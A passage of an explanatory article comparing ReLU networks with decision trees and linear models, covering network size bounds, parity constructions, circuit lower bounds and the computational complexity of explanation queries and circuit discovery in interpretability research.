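The general constructions are far larger. *Two Hidden Layers Suffice* (Zimmermann, 2026) reduced the second layer for N numbers from about 2^(N²) neurons to 2^O(N log N), where the exponent grows in proportion to N log N. Its formula still gives 315,872 second-layer neurons for six numbers and about 1.25 trillion for ten. A tournament for ten numbers needs only about thirty neurons in total, across four hidden layers.

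Much smaller two-layer networks may exist, since nobody has proved that the second layer must grow with N. But Safran (2026) proved in *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* that the wider of the two layers needs roughly N²/8 neurons. For a hundred numbers, that layer needs at least 1,224 neurons, while a tournament needs about 300 in total.

The two-layer networks also need precise weights. One proof by Brunck and colleagues divides by n!, which is 3,628,800 for ten numbers. They note that some division is unavoidable, because an earlier theorem implies that the denominators of the weights must include every prime up to roughly √n. Myrisiotis's weights are multiples of 1/6, which a computer using binary fractions can't store exactly. Rounding the weights prevents the terms from cancelling exactly, so the output only approximates the maximum.

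Depth beyond two hidden layers doesn't let ReLU networks compute anything new, although it can make them much smaller. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (Krishnan and Mossel, 2026) describes functions that deep networks of constant width can compute exactly, but that networks with only a few layers need exponential width to compute. Converting a deep network into a two-layer one would not make it easier to interpret if the result had a trillion neurons.

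### Trees and polynomials are universal too

Universality does not by itself make a model uninterpretable, since decision trees are universal too and can be interpreted. On yes/no inputs, a tree that tests every input has a separate leaf for each row of the truth table, so it can compute any Boolean function. On real inputs, a tree can test whether a number is above a cutoff, and enough of these tests divide a bounded region into arbitrarily small boxes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states that a continuous function is uniformly continuous on a bounded region that includes its edges. The boxes can therefore be made small enough that the function is nearly constant on each one, and the tree can approximate it by storing one number per leaf.

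Polynomials are universal as well, by a nineteenth-century theorem of Weierstrass. Leshno and colleagues even use this theorem to prove that networks are universal. If σ is smooth, the difference between two neurons, [σ(θ + hx) − σ(θ)]/h, approaches a multiple of x as h shrinks. Similar combinations of more neurons approach x², x³ and so on. Networks can therefore approximate every polynomial, and through polynomials every continuous function. (For activation functions with corners or jumps, such as ReLU, the proof smooths them first by averaging shifted copies.)

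A linear model on the raw inputs is the only model considered here that is not universal, and it cannot compute even XOR. Adding products of the inputs as extra inputs removes this limitation. The model can then compute XOR as x + y − 2xy and the loan rule as x₁x₂ + x₁x₃ + x₂x₃ − 2x₁x₂x₃. Twenty yes/no facts have more than a million such products, and a linear model that uses all of them can compute any rule about those facts.

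The trees people find readable are small, and small trees aren't universal, but neither is any network of a fixed size. A fair comparison has to be between trees and networks of limited size, and universality doesn't distinguish those.

A network that isn't a universal approximator can still be hard to interpret. If the neurons in a one-hidden-layer network square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, the network can compute only quadratic functions, but a quadratic function of a thousand inputs has about half a million coefficients.

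### What the type of model reveals

A weaker version of the argument holds. A universal class puts no limit on what a trained model might be doing, so a reader learns very little about the model from knowing its class. In a linear model, a reader knows before seeing the weights that an extra £1,000 of income changes every applicant's score by the same amount. In a network, the same £1,000 might raise one applicant's score and lower another's, and the only way to find out is to examine that network.

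This is an advantage of linear models that trees don't share, because a tree can also reward extra income in one branch and penalise it in another. But a model can offer this kind of guarantee even if people can't follow how it works. If all of a ReLU network's weights, excluding biases, are zero or positive, raising an input can never lower the output, however large and complicated the network is. A bank could use such a network to promise that extra income never counts against anyone, even if it couldn't explain the rest of the calculation.

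Universal approximation also describes the range of functions a network could represent. There is evidence that trained networks tend towards simple functions, so training may use little of that range.

Universality can't explain why a network should be harder to examine than a tree that does the same job. The x² example suggests that the number of parts isn't the whole answer. A tree needs 32 leaves to match the four-neuron network's accuracy of 1/64, because each leaf gives a single value and can cover only 1/32 of the range. Yet any input passes through at most five yes/no tests on its way to a leaf, while the network's output can depend on all four neurons at once.

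## How much more compact can a network be than a tree or a linear model?

For some rules, the smallest decision tree is exponentially larger than the smallest network, a far wider gap than the one between the 32 leaves and four neurons needed for x². The standard example is parity, which is true when an odd number of the inputs are 1. Computers use parity to detect errors in stored data, because one flipped bit always changes the parity. With two inputs, parity is XOR.

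### A million leaves or twenty neurons

A decision tree that computes parity has to test all n inputs on every path. If a path skipped x₅, two sets of inputs that differ only in x₅ would reach the same leaf and get the same answer, even though one has an odd number of 1s and the other an even number. Each leaf therefore covers only one row of the truth table, so the tree has 2ⁿ leaves, or 1,048,576 for 20 inputs.

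Allowing mistakes does little to shrink the tree. If the path to a leaf skips even one input, the leaf is right for exactly half the rows that reach it, so a tree that is right for 90% of the rows still needs at least 838,861 leaves.

A network can add up the inputs first. Let s be the number of 1s. The output has to be 0 when s is even and 1 when s is odd, so its graph can be a zigzag that rises from 0 to 1, falls back to 0, rises again and so on. A neuron ReLU(s − k) has no effect until s reaches k, and from there it changes the slope of the graph by its output weight. The first neuron sets the slope to 1. At each later whole number the slope has to change by 2, alternately down and up:

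parity = ReLU(s) − 2ReLU(s − 1) + 2ReLU(s − 2) − … ± 2ReLU(s − n + 1)

For s = 3, this gives 3 − 4 + 2 = 1. With two inputs, the formula is the same as the first XOR network. Mukherjee and Basu state that n ReLUs are enough for n inputs, so 20 neurons are enough for 20 inputs. Each neuron is connected to all 20 inputs, so the network has about 440 weights and biases, far fewer than the tree's million leaves.

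### How little linear models can express

No linear model can compute the parity of two or more inputs, because setting all but two of them to 0 turns parity into XOR, which a linear model can't compute. With 20 inputs, the best linear model gets about 59% of the truth table's rows right, not much better than the 50% expected from guessing.

Parity is one of many functions out of reach, and their share grows quickly with the number of inputs.

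| Inputs | Boolean functions | Functions a linear model can compute | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 14 | 88% |
| 3 | 256 | 104 | 41% |
| 4 | 65,536 | 1,882 | 3% |

The two functions of two inputs that a linear model cannot compute are XOR and its opposite. The limit of 14 follows from geometry. A linear model of two inputs has three adjustable numbers, two weights and a threshold, so each model is a point in three-dimensional space. Each row of the truth table corresponds to a plane through the origin, with models that output yes for that row on one side and those that output no on the other. Four planes through one point divide space into at most 14 regions, and all the models in a region compute the same function. For 20 inputs, the same argument gives an upper bound of 2⁴⁰⁰ functions out of 2^1,048,576.

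When a linear model exists, it can be far more compact than a tree. Suppose the bank records 21 yes-or-no facts about each applicant and approves anyone with at least 11 yeses. A linear model needs 21 equal weights and a threshold of 11. A path through a tree can end only after 11 yeses or 11 noes, so the tree needs 705,432 leaves, whatever order it tests the facts in. Each applicant goes through at most 21 tests, so any one decision is easy to follow, but nobody could take in the whole tree.

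### Reuse

Trees grow so large partly because they can't reuse a result. A circuit can compute the parity of 20 bits by taking the XOR of x₁ and x₂, then the XOR of that result and x₃, and so on, with a single wire carrying the parity so far. Each XOR takes four AND, OR and NOT gates, so 76 gates are enough for all 19 XORs.

In the tree, the first 19 levels of tests lead to 524,288 separate branches, each with its own test of x₂₀. These tests differ only in whether the count so far is odd or even. If branches could rejoin, two copies of each test after the first would be enough, for a total of 39.

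Reuse saves even more work in some arithmetic. The determinant of a 20 × 20 matrix combines about 2.4 billion billion products, adding some and subtracting others. Gaussian elimination, the standard method, reuses intermediate results and needs only about 5,000 operations. *Computational Complexity* compares the determinant with the permanent, which adds all the same products and so can't be computed by Gaussian elimination.

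Lack of reuse accounts for only part of the gap on parity. Every neuron in the parity network adds up all 20 inputs, while a tree tests one input at a time. A tree that could test the sum s would need only 21 leaves, one for each value from 0 to 20.

### Translating between trees and networks

Turning a tree into a network is cheap. On yes/no inputs, an applicant reaches a leaf by meeting every condition on its path, and one ReLU can compute an AND of any number of conditions. The loan tree has three leaves that approve, so three neurons reproduce it:

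ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1) + ReLU(−x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1)

The middle neuron outputs 1 only for an applicant with a steady income, a bad record and a guarantor.

The output of a tree that tests real numbers has jumps, which a ReLU network can't copy exactly. But if x is an income in whole pounds, the two ReLUs that copy a threshold gate also match the test "is x at least c?" for every applicant. A tree with 1,000 leaves has 999 tests, so it can be converted into a network of fewer than 3,000 neurons.

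The reverse translation can increase size exponentially, as parity shows, and with real-valued inputs an exact translation may not exist. For example, a linear model that outputs yes whenever x is greater than y has a slanted boundary between yes and no. A tree that tests one input at a time can only approximate this boundary with a staircase. With 50 leaves, it can cut the unit square into 25 columns, divide each column once, and misclassify 1% of the area.

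The claim that neural networks are decision trees is true of ReLU networks if the tree may test weighted sums and store a formula in each leaf. The tree tests each neuron in turn, layer by layer, for a positive sum. Once all the signs are fixed, the network reduces to a single linear formula, which goes in the leaf.

For a network of 300 neurons, such a tree could have up to 2³⁰⁰ leaves, though often most of them are unreachable. In the parity network, the neurons switch on in order as s grows, so only 21 of about a million leaves can be reached. The translation helps with single decisions, since the leaf an applicant reaches holds the exact linear formula the network applied. But it doesn't show that networks are readable. People can read a tree when it is small and each test concerns one input, and the translated tree usually has neither property.

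### What depth saves

Deep networks can be exponentially smaller even than trees of this more powerful kind. Consider the function

T(x) = 2ReLU(x) − 4ReLU(x − ½),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½ and falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying T again to the result gives a graph with two peaks, because the first T runs through the whole range from 0 to 1 twice, once on the way up and once on the way down. Each further layer doubles the number of straight pieces.

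Ten layers of two neurons therefore produce a sawtooth with 1,024 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer, each neuron adds at most one bend, so matching this sawtooth takes at least 1,023 neurons. A tree with a linear formula in each leaf needs 1,024 leaves.

The sawtooth also gives a smaller network for parity. For 20 inputs, the network divides the number of 1s by 32 and applies T five times. If 13 inputs are 1, the values are 13/32, 13/16, 3/8, 3/4, 1/2 and finally 1, which means the count is odd. This works because each step folds the range in half and always places odd counts on odd counts. The network needs ten neurons instead of twenty, and for 1,000 inputs it needs twenty instead of a thousand. The smaller network is arguably harder to understand, since a value like 3/8 is hard to relate to the number of 1s.

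Safran credits Matus Telgarsky with pioneering this method of counting pieces, and notes that researchers often regard its target functions as pathological because their slopes grow exponentially with depth. In the ten-layer sawtooth, moving x by a thousandth can take the output from 0 almost to 1. But the same construction can also help with smooth functions. The sum x − T(x)/4 − T(T(x))/16 − … approaches x², and ten layers with at most thirty neurons in total bring the error between 0 and 1 below one in four million. A single hidden layer would need more than 700 neurons to match that accuracy. Safran also cites considerable evidence that networks have difficulty learning such rapid oscillations, so trained networks may not achieve this saving.

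The maximum of N numbers is a better-behaved example, since the output never changes faster than the inputs. Brunck and colleagues proved in October 2026 that two hidden layers can compute it exactly, but Safran had already shown that the wider layer of any such network needs at least roughly N²/8 neurons, or about 125 billion for a million numbers. Safran also showed that with three hidden layers, the widest needs at least 0.1 × N^(4/3) neurons when N is large, or 10 million for a million numbers. A tournament of pairwise comparisons uses 20 hidden layers for a million numbers, none wider than about 1.5 million neurons.

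The proof uses the fact that the graph of the maximum bends wherever two of the N inputs tie for largest, which gives one bend for each of the N(N − 1)/2 pairs. If the network is too narrow, its first layer lacks so many of these bends that some group of inputs has none between any two of its members. Giving all the other inputs very low values then makes the first layer linear on this group, so the proof can delete that layer and repeat the argument with fewer inputs and one fewer layer.

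### Why it is hard to prove that no small circuit exists

Safran's bound is stronger than the known bounds for comparable threshold circuits, but it doesn't carry over to them directly. On Boolean inputs only the corners of the cube matter, so a proof can't rely on bends between them and has to rule out every small arrangement of gates. Counting shows that nearly all functions of 1,000 bits need more than 10²⁹⁷ gates, without identifying a specific one.

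Researchers have mostly used gate elimination to prove lower bounds on circuit size for specific functions. They set one input to 0 or 1, show that this makes several gates redundant, and repeat until few inputs are left. If every step removes three gates, the original circuit for n inputs had at least about 3n gates. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) lists a record lower bound of 3.1n from 2022 and an improvement to 3.5n in 2026. *A (17/7−o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cites a proof of a lower bound of about 4n, or 4,000 gates for 1,000 input bits. Its own bound, for an NP-complete problem, is only about 2.4n.

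All these bounds grow in proportion to n. The first faster-growing bound for general circuits came from a proof about matrix multiplication that OpenAI published on 24 November 2026. One step in that proof concerns element distinctness, the problem of checking whether all the numbers in a list are different. According to the Dutch news site WATTBA's *AI-bewijs van OpenAI bevat mogelijk ongemerkt antwoord op vraag* (2026), the computer scientist Or Zamir noticed a day later that this step also gives a bound for Boolean circuits. Daniel Weis wrote out the derivation the same day and checked it in Lean. OpenAI had not mentioned this consequence, and Zamir did not know whether anyone there had seen its importance.

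The theorem concerns lists of 2^w numbers with 2w bits each. If n is the total number of bits, a circuit needs at least on the order of n(log n)^η gates, where η is some fixed number above 0. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) gives another Lean proof of the link to circuits, which replaces each gate with a few nodes from the kind of network OpenAI analysed. The proof gives no value for η, so the bound may be only slightly above n. However, η can't exceed 1, because sorting the list and comparing neighbours takes only on the order of n log n gates.

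Reuse of intermediate results is one reason such proofs are hard. In 2019 Anna Gál and Robere proved a higher bound for element distinctness, on the order of (n/log n)^(3/2), for comparator circuits, which have a limited ability to copy those results. For circuits that can copy freely, theorists had no bound above linear until Weis's derivation.

The new theorem is far from proving P ≠ NP. As *Asymptotic Spectral Geometry and the Complexity of Tensors* (2026) points out, the theorem doesn't show that any problem in NP needs more than polynomially many gates. It also gives no similar bound on the number of neurons, because it applies to gates with two inputs and a single neuron can have thousands.

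Threshold gates are closer to neurons, and even circuits with two layers of them are hard to analyse. Kane and Williams proved in 2016 that some function in P needs nearly n^1.5 threshold gates at depth two. Other researchers soon raised the exponent to nearly 2, and Chen, Tal and Wang raised it to nearly 2.5 in *Super-quadratic Lower Bounds for Depth-2 Linear Threshold Circuits* (2026). These higher bounds are for functions from a much larger class than P, those computable in exponential time by an algorithm that can get the answer to any NP problem in a single step.

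Chen and colleagues use a method that connects such proofs with the analysis of models. Ryan Williams had shown that if an algorithm can analyse a class of circuits even slightly faster than trying every input, then some function has no small circuit in that class. Chen and colleagues' algorithm estimates the share of inputs that make the circuit output 1. It fixes most of the inputs, which usually makes most of the gates constant. The remaining circuits are of few enough types to be covered by a table.

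Nag (2026), in *Almost-Everywhere Near-Cubic Wire Lower Bounds*, proves a lower bound of n³/(log n)¹² on the number of connections rather than gates. For n = 1,000 the divisor is larger than n³, so the bound is informative only for enormous inputs. Mukherjee and Basu proved that a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and a threshold output needs almost n neurons to match a certain function on clearly more than half of its inputs.

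Progress on arithmetic circuits has been much faster. In August 2026 OpenAI proved that computing the permanent of an n × n matrix takes at least on the order of n² log log n operations. In November Anthropic raised the lower bound to 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some constant c, which grows faster than any polynomial. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, reports that OpenAI proved a slightly weaker bound later the same day, and that the best known method for computing the permanent takes about 2ⁿ operations. After further results the following night, Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far".

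Current methods can therefore show that a tree for parity must be very large, but they can rarely show that a trained network has to be as large as it is. If a hospital uses a network with a million neurons, we usually cannot prove that the same decisions require more than a thousand.

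## Which questions about a model become harder to answer?

Some questions that can be answered quickly for a decision tree or a linear model take exponential time for a neural network in the worst case, with any known algorithm. One example is finding the smallest change to a rejected loan application that would have got it approved. Barceló and colleagues compared how hard it is to answer several such explanation queries, or precisely stated questions about a model's decision. Their results support the common view that networks are harder to interpret than trees or linear models, but don't establish whether trees or linear models are easier.

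### Four queries

The models in this comparison have yes/no inputs and a yes/no output. In terms of the loan example, the queries are:

- Fewest changes: can changing at most k of an applicant's facts reverse the decision?
- Checking a sufficient reason: do certain facts about the applicant fix the decision, whatever the other facts are?
- Smallest sufficient reason: do any k or fewer of the applicant's facts fix the decision?
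- Counting completions: if we know only some of the facts, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

Barceló and colleagues treat decision trees as a special case of free binary decision diagrams, in which branches may rejoin but no path tests the same input twice. The 39-test version of the parity tree is one such diagram.

| Query | Free binary decision diagrams, including trees | Linear models | ReLU networks |
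|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Checking a sufficient reason | Polynomial | Polynomial | coNP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | Polynomial | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Counting completions | Polynomial | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial" here means polynomial in the size of the model. The class coNP mirrors NP: every "no" has evidence that an algorithm can check quickly. If a supposed sufficient reason is not sufficient, that evidence is one applicant who shares the stated facts but gets the opposite decision. Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if an algorithm could get the answer to any NP problem in a single step. #P contains problems that involve counting the pieces of evidence, not just checking whether any exists. Theorists believe, but have not proved, that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder than NP-complete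 and coNP-complete ones, and that #P-complete problems are harder still.

### A linear model worked by hand

Suppose a bank approves anyone with 3a + 2b + 2c + d ≥ 5, where each variable is 1 if the applicant has that feature and 0 otherwise. The applicant (1, 1, 0, 1) has a, b and d but not c, and scores 6. Losing a would lower the score to 3, so one change can reverse the decision. Having a and b guarantees a score of at least 5 whatever c and d are, so {a, b} is a sufficient reason for the approval. No smaller set is sufficient, because no single feature guarantees a score above 3.

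The same method works for every linear model. It first calculates how much each fact supports the current decision, which here is 3 for a, 2 for b, 1 for d and −2 for c, since the applicant lacks c and gaining it would raise the score. Changing the most supportive facts first reverses the decision with the fewest changes. Fixing the most supportive facts first, and stopping once even the worst values of the others can't change the outcome, gives a smallest sufficient reason. With ten thousand inputs, this is little more work than sorting a list.

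Sorting doesn't help us count the completions that the bank approves. If we know only that a is 1, the bank approves six of the eight completions, but with n unknown facts there are 2ⁿ completions. Barceló and colleagues prove that counting the approved ones is #P-complete by encoding the known problem of counting how many selections of items with given weights stay within a knapsack's weight limit.

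Linear models still have an advantage over networks on this counting problem. The hardness proof relies on very large weights. If the weights are small whole numbers, a program can go through the facts one by one and record how many combinations give each total. For 50 facts with weights from 1 to 100, it tracks at most 5,001 totals instead of about a quadrillion combinations. Even with large weights, a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the count as accurately as desired. Barceló and colleagues show that neither method works for networks, under standard assumptions.

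### What a tree has already worked out

Counting the cases a decision tree approves is easy because each leaf covers a known number of cases. In the loan tree, the leaf for a steady income and a good record covers two of the eight possible applicants, since the guarantor makes no difference. The other two approving leaves cover one applicant each, so the tree approves four.

To verify that a set of facts is a sufficient reason for an answer, a program deletes the branches those facts rule out and checks whether all the remaining leaves give that answer. To find the fewest changes that would reverse the answer, it goes through each path to a leaf with the opposite answer and counts the tests on which the applicant would need a different result. If branches rejoin, there may be too many paths to list, so the program works upwards from the leaves and stores at each test the fewest changes needed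 from there.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete even for decision trees. The proof uses a tree that tests facts in a fixed order until it finds one that the applicant lacks. It then approves the applicant if they have at least one of that fact's listed substitutes, all of which come later in the order. For an applicant who has every fact, a set of facts is a sufficient reason exactly when every fact outside the set has a substitute inside it. Finding the smallest such set is equivalent to a graph problem known to be NP-complete.

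An applicant may be satisfied with a reason that isn't the smallest. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (Bassan, Amir and Katz, 2024) describes a method that starts with all the applicant's facts and goes through them one at a time, dropping each one if the rest are still sufficient. For a tree with n inputs, this takes n quick checks. No fact in the final list can be dropped, though a different order might have given a shorter list.

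### Why networks are hard to question

The proof for networks turns a logical formula into a network. Barceló and colleagues do this for any Boolean circuit with the gate constructions described earlier, but for some formulas a single hidden layer is enough. Take this one, in which each bracket is called a clause:

(x OR y OR z) AND (x OR NOT y OR z) AND (NOT x OR NOT y OR NOT z)

Each clause fails for only one combination of x, y and z, and one neuron can detect that combination:

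ReLU(1 − x − y − z), ReLU(y − x − z), ReLU(x + y + z − 2)

The network approves if the three outputs add up to less than ½, which means no clause has failed. It rejects (0, 0, 0) because the first clause fails. Can changing up to three facts reverse this rejection? It can, because (1, 0, 0) satisfies every clause.

For any formula of this type that (0, 0, 0) doesn't satisfy, the answer is yes exactly when some other combination does. Deciding whether such a combination exists is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT, so the fewest-changes query is at least as hard. Checking a sufficient reason is also hard, because an empty list of facts is a sufficient reason for rejection by the same network exactly when the network rejects everyone, which happens only when no combination satisfies the formula.

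Finding the fewest changes can be hard even when finding some change is easy. In Barceló and colleagues' proof, the inputs are the points of a graph, and each clause requires at least one end of a particular line to be 1. This is like placing guards at the junctions of a museum so that every corridor has a guard at one or both ends. A guard at every junction works, but finding the smallest number of guards is NP-complete. A lender with a model like this could easily tell applicants one way to get the loan, but might be unable to find the least demanding way.

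Finding the smallest sufficient reason requires one search inside another. The outer search is over exponentially many sets of facts, and checking each set requires an inner search for any possible applicant who shares those facts but gets a different decision.

Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to prove that a network is safe. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) defines verification as deciding whether any input in a permitted range produces an unsafe output. Checking a sufficient reason is a special case, so verification is at least as hard. Allowing inputs between 0 and 1 doesn't make the problem easy. In the clause network, setting all three inputs to ½ makes every neuron output 0, so the network approves them even though ½ is not a truth value. To prevent this, we can add the function T(x) from the sawtooth example for each input and approve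 only if the total is exactly 0. For inputs from 0 to 1, T(x) is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, so the network again approves only solutions to the formula.

Some questions about a network remain easy to answer. We can find out whether changing one particular fact would reverse a decision by running the network again. With 100 facts, trying every pair takes 4,950 runs, but trying every set of ten would take about 17 trillion.

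### Shapley values and unrealistic inputs

Many explanation tools report Shapley values, which divide the credit for a decision among the inputs. If an applicant's facts are revealed to a model one at a time, each fact changes the probability of approval by some amount. The fact's Shapley value is the average of that change over all possible orders.

Suppose that each fact in the example rule 3a + 2b + 2c + d ≥ 5 is independently as likely to be 1 as 0. The probability of approval is 7/16 before we know any of the facts, and 1 once we know that the applicant is (1, 1, 0, 1). Shapley values divide this increase among the facts, with about 0.36 for a, 0.32 for b, 0.03 for d and −0.14 for c.

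*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) reports that calculating exact Shapley values for independent inputs takes polynomial time for trees but is #P-complete for linear models and networks. For linear models, the yes/no threshold causes the difficulty. If we explain the score instead of the decision, each input's Shapley value is its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For input a, that is 3 × ½, or 1.5.

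Trees can lose their advantage if explanations have to leave out unrealistic cases. A sufficient reason normally has to hold for every completion, even one that describes an 18-year-old with 30 years of work experience. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) use a second model to filter out unrealistic inputs, and prove that explaining the two models together is at least as hard as explaining the second one alone. In their example, a tree distinguishes images of the digits 0 and 1, and finding a sufficient reason with no superfluous pixels takes polynomial time. But recognising which images show a digit at all may require a neural network, and the task then becomes NP-hard.

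### Questions about the whole model

Bassan, Amir and Katz's 2024 paper also covers questions about all possible applicants at once. A global sufficient reason is a set of inputs that determines every decision the model could make, so the other inputs never matter. For linear models, checking such a set is coNP-complete, although checking a reason for one applicant is easy. For trees and networks, finding the smallest global reason is easier than finding the smallest reason for one applicant. The complexity drops from NP-complete to polynomial time for trees, and from Σ₂ᵖ-complete to coNP-complete for networks.

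Finding a smallest sufficient reason is easier for the whole model than for a single decision because there are fewer candidates. If a bank requires 11 yes answers out of 21 and an applicant has all 21, any 11 of them guarantee approval, so that decision has 352,716 smallest sufficient reasons. Bassan and colleagues prove that the whole model has only one sufficient reason with no superfluous inputs. It consists of every input that could change the decision for at least one applicant, so an algorithm can test each input separately.

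In a linear model, it can be hard to tell whether an input ever affects a decision. Under the rule 3a + 2b + 2c + d ≥ 5, d changes the outcome for an applicant who has b and c but not a, because they score 4 without d and 5 with it. If the threshold were 7, d would never affect a decision, despite its weight of 1, because no combination of a, b and c scores exactly 6. With many large weights, checking whether any combination gives a particular total is the NP-complete problem subset sum. A regulator who wanted to know whether sex ever affects a bank model's decisions would face this problem, but could avoid it by requiring sex to have a weight of zero.

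### Combining models and adding layers

Many models used in practice are ensembles, such as random forests, in which a large number of trees vote on each decision. Bassan and colleagues (2025) show that the four queries are as hard for ensembles of trees as for networks, even if every tree is small.

Using fewer trees in an ensemble simplifies analysis more than using smaller trees. If a query is easy to answer for a single tree, a program can answer it for the ensemble by checking every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each give a million combinations, while 100 trees with eight leaves each give about 10⁹⁰.

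Combining two linear models is enough to make the fewest-changes query NP-complete. Suppose an ensemble approves an applicant only if both its models do. If one model accepts totals of at least 100 and the other accepts totals of at most 100, the ensemble accepts only a total of exactly 100, so finding an applicant it would approve is the subset-sum problem again. Combining neural networks does not make the query harder in this way, because one larger network can compute the outputs of several and count their votes.

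The table of queries doesn't distinguish shallow networks from deep ones, since a few layers are enough for all the hardness proofs. Barceló and colleagues therefore used parameterized complexity, which measures how running time depends on a second number besides the input size, such as the number of changes allowed. For example, finding k guards for the museum takes about 2ᵏ steps times the size of the floor plan, which is manageable if k is small. Finding k people who are all friends with one another in a group of n seems to need a number of steps that grows like nᵏ. By this measure, the fewest-changes query is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided that a certain hierarchy of problems doesn't collapse. The theorem applies only to networks whose weights have few digits, and it doesn't show that each additional layer makes queries harder to answer.

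Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that finding a smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard even for networks with one hidden layer.

### Searching for mechanistic circuits

Adolfi and colleagues mainly study the search for mechanistic circuits, the parts of a trained network that carry out particular tasks. They call a set of neurons sufficient if it gives the same output as the full network when all other neurons are set to zero. Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of at most a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input, and Σ₂ᵖ-complete if the circuit has to match the network on every input. The problem remains hard even if the network's depth is limited, or if the circuit only has to be close to the smallest.

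A less ambitious search, for a quasi-minimal circuit, is easy. Adolfi and colleagues define this as a circuit that works and contains at least one known neuron without which it would fail. If neurons are removed one at a time in a fixed order, some removal must break the network, because the full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range finds such a removal in about 20 tests for a million neurons. The neurons left just before that removal form the circuit, but all except the one removed next may be unnecessary.

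Even a circuit with no unnecessary parts can be misleading. Hadad and colleagues give the example of a toy network that combines six parts with XOR and always outputs x₂. One part computes x₂ and is a circuit by itself. Two others compute x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂, and combining them also gives x₂. This pair fails if either part is missing, so a researcher who found it might think that x₁ was important to the network's answer, though the single-part circuit shows that it isn't.

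These results may help explain why the circuits that researchers find often match a network on the test examples but not on other inputs. Adolfi and colleagues argue that current search methods, which run in polynomial time, are suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits for a limited set of inputs. These methods can't be expected to find the smallest circuits or to guarantee a match on every input.

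### The end of the exponential time hypothesis

In October 2026, OpenAI and then Anthropic disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which many researchers had used to estimate how long hard problems take. The hypothesis was that every algorithm for 3-SAT takes at least 2^(cn) steps for formulas with n variables, where c is a fixed number above 0. As Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^O(n log log n/√log n) steps, so the exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

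The faster algorithm doesn't change any entry in the table of queries. Problems are NP-complete because every problem in NP translates into them, and the algorithm doesn't affect those translations. Its running time is also still far from polynomial.

The finer estimates do need revision. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) propose relying on an older, weaker hypothesis from 1990, which implies that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. They show that many of the old bounds still hold with slightly smaller exponents. Their method also applies to the clause network, which has one neuron for each clause. If the older hypothesis is true, no algorithm can answer every fewest-changes query in 2^(N^0.99) steps, where N is the number of connections in the network.

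Other results can rest on the assumption that, in the sense of parameterized complexity, finding k mutual friends is harder than finding k guards. *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]* (Molter, 2026) uses this assumption to recover some of the bounds that formerly depended on the exponential time hypothesis. Adolfi and colleagues' results on networks of limited depth depend on the same assumption, so the refutation does not affect them.

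The new algorithm is unlikely to make large networks easier to analyse. With logarithms to base 2, log log n/√log n is still about 0.97 for a million variables, and the expression for its running time also contains an unspecified constant. The standard method of translating a network into a 3-SAT formula also adds a variable for every gate, so a network with 60 yes/no inputs and a billion gates would become a formula with about a billion variables. Trying all 2⁶⁰ inputs would take a huge amount of work, but far less than the algorithm's running time suggests for a formula of that size.

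Fortnow similarly points out that the algorithm does not speed up the travelling salesman problem, because the translation needs too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) finds the same obstacle in graph problems whose solutions must be connected. The new algorithm speeds up the museum problem, but it is not clear that it speeds up a version in which the guarded junctions must form one connected group.

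### Rare cases and human readers

All these results concern worst cases, and a trained network may not be one. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest looking for features that predict how hard a model is to interpret in practice. Adolfi and colleagues reply that too little is known about the structure of trained networks to assume they are easy cases. They add that the mixed results of circuit searches so far fit the theory.

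Hadad and colleagues showed experimentally that some hard questions can be answered in practice. They used a verification program to find circuits in several image-recognition networks, and proved that the circuits' outputs stay close to the full network's throughout a region around each test image. Circuits found by testing sample inputs stopped matching the full network after even tiny changes to the image. But the networks were standard test cases for verification programs, so the results don't show that the method would work on the largest models.

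A different objection is that the comparison measures computing time relative to model size, which favours large models. The tree for the parity of 20 inputs has about a million leaves, and counting its approvals means going through them. Counting the approvals of the 20-neuron parity network by brute force takes about a million runs. The tree counts as easy and the brute-force method for the network as exponential, largely because the tree is so much bigger. In effect, building the tree already involved doing the exhaustive search and storing the results.

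But some compact models are easy to query. The 39-test diagram computes the same parity function, and every query except the smallest sufficient reason is easy for diagrams of its type. The linear model for the rule that requires 11 yeses out of 21 is also far smaller than any tree for it, and its small weights make all four queries easy. These models are compact because they combine their inputs in restricted ways, and algorithms can exploit those restrictions. A network can encode any formula at a similar size, so there is probably no method that is fast for every network.

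Being able to compute answers quickly also doesn't mean that people can understand a model. Nobody could read the million-leaf parity tree, while the two-neuron loan network is easy to follow although it belongs to the hardest class in the table. Even a correct answer may not help much. An applicant with all 21 facts who is told that 11 particular ones were sufficient for approval might well ask why the bank named those rather than any of the other 352,715 sets of 11.

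## If networks are like circuits, why can their neurons not be read as gates?

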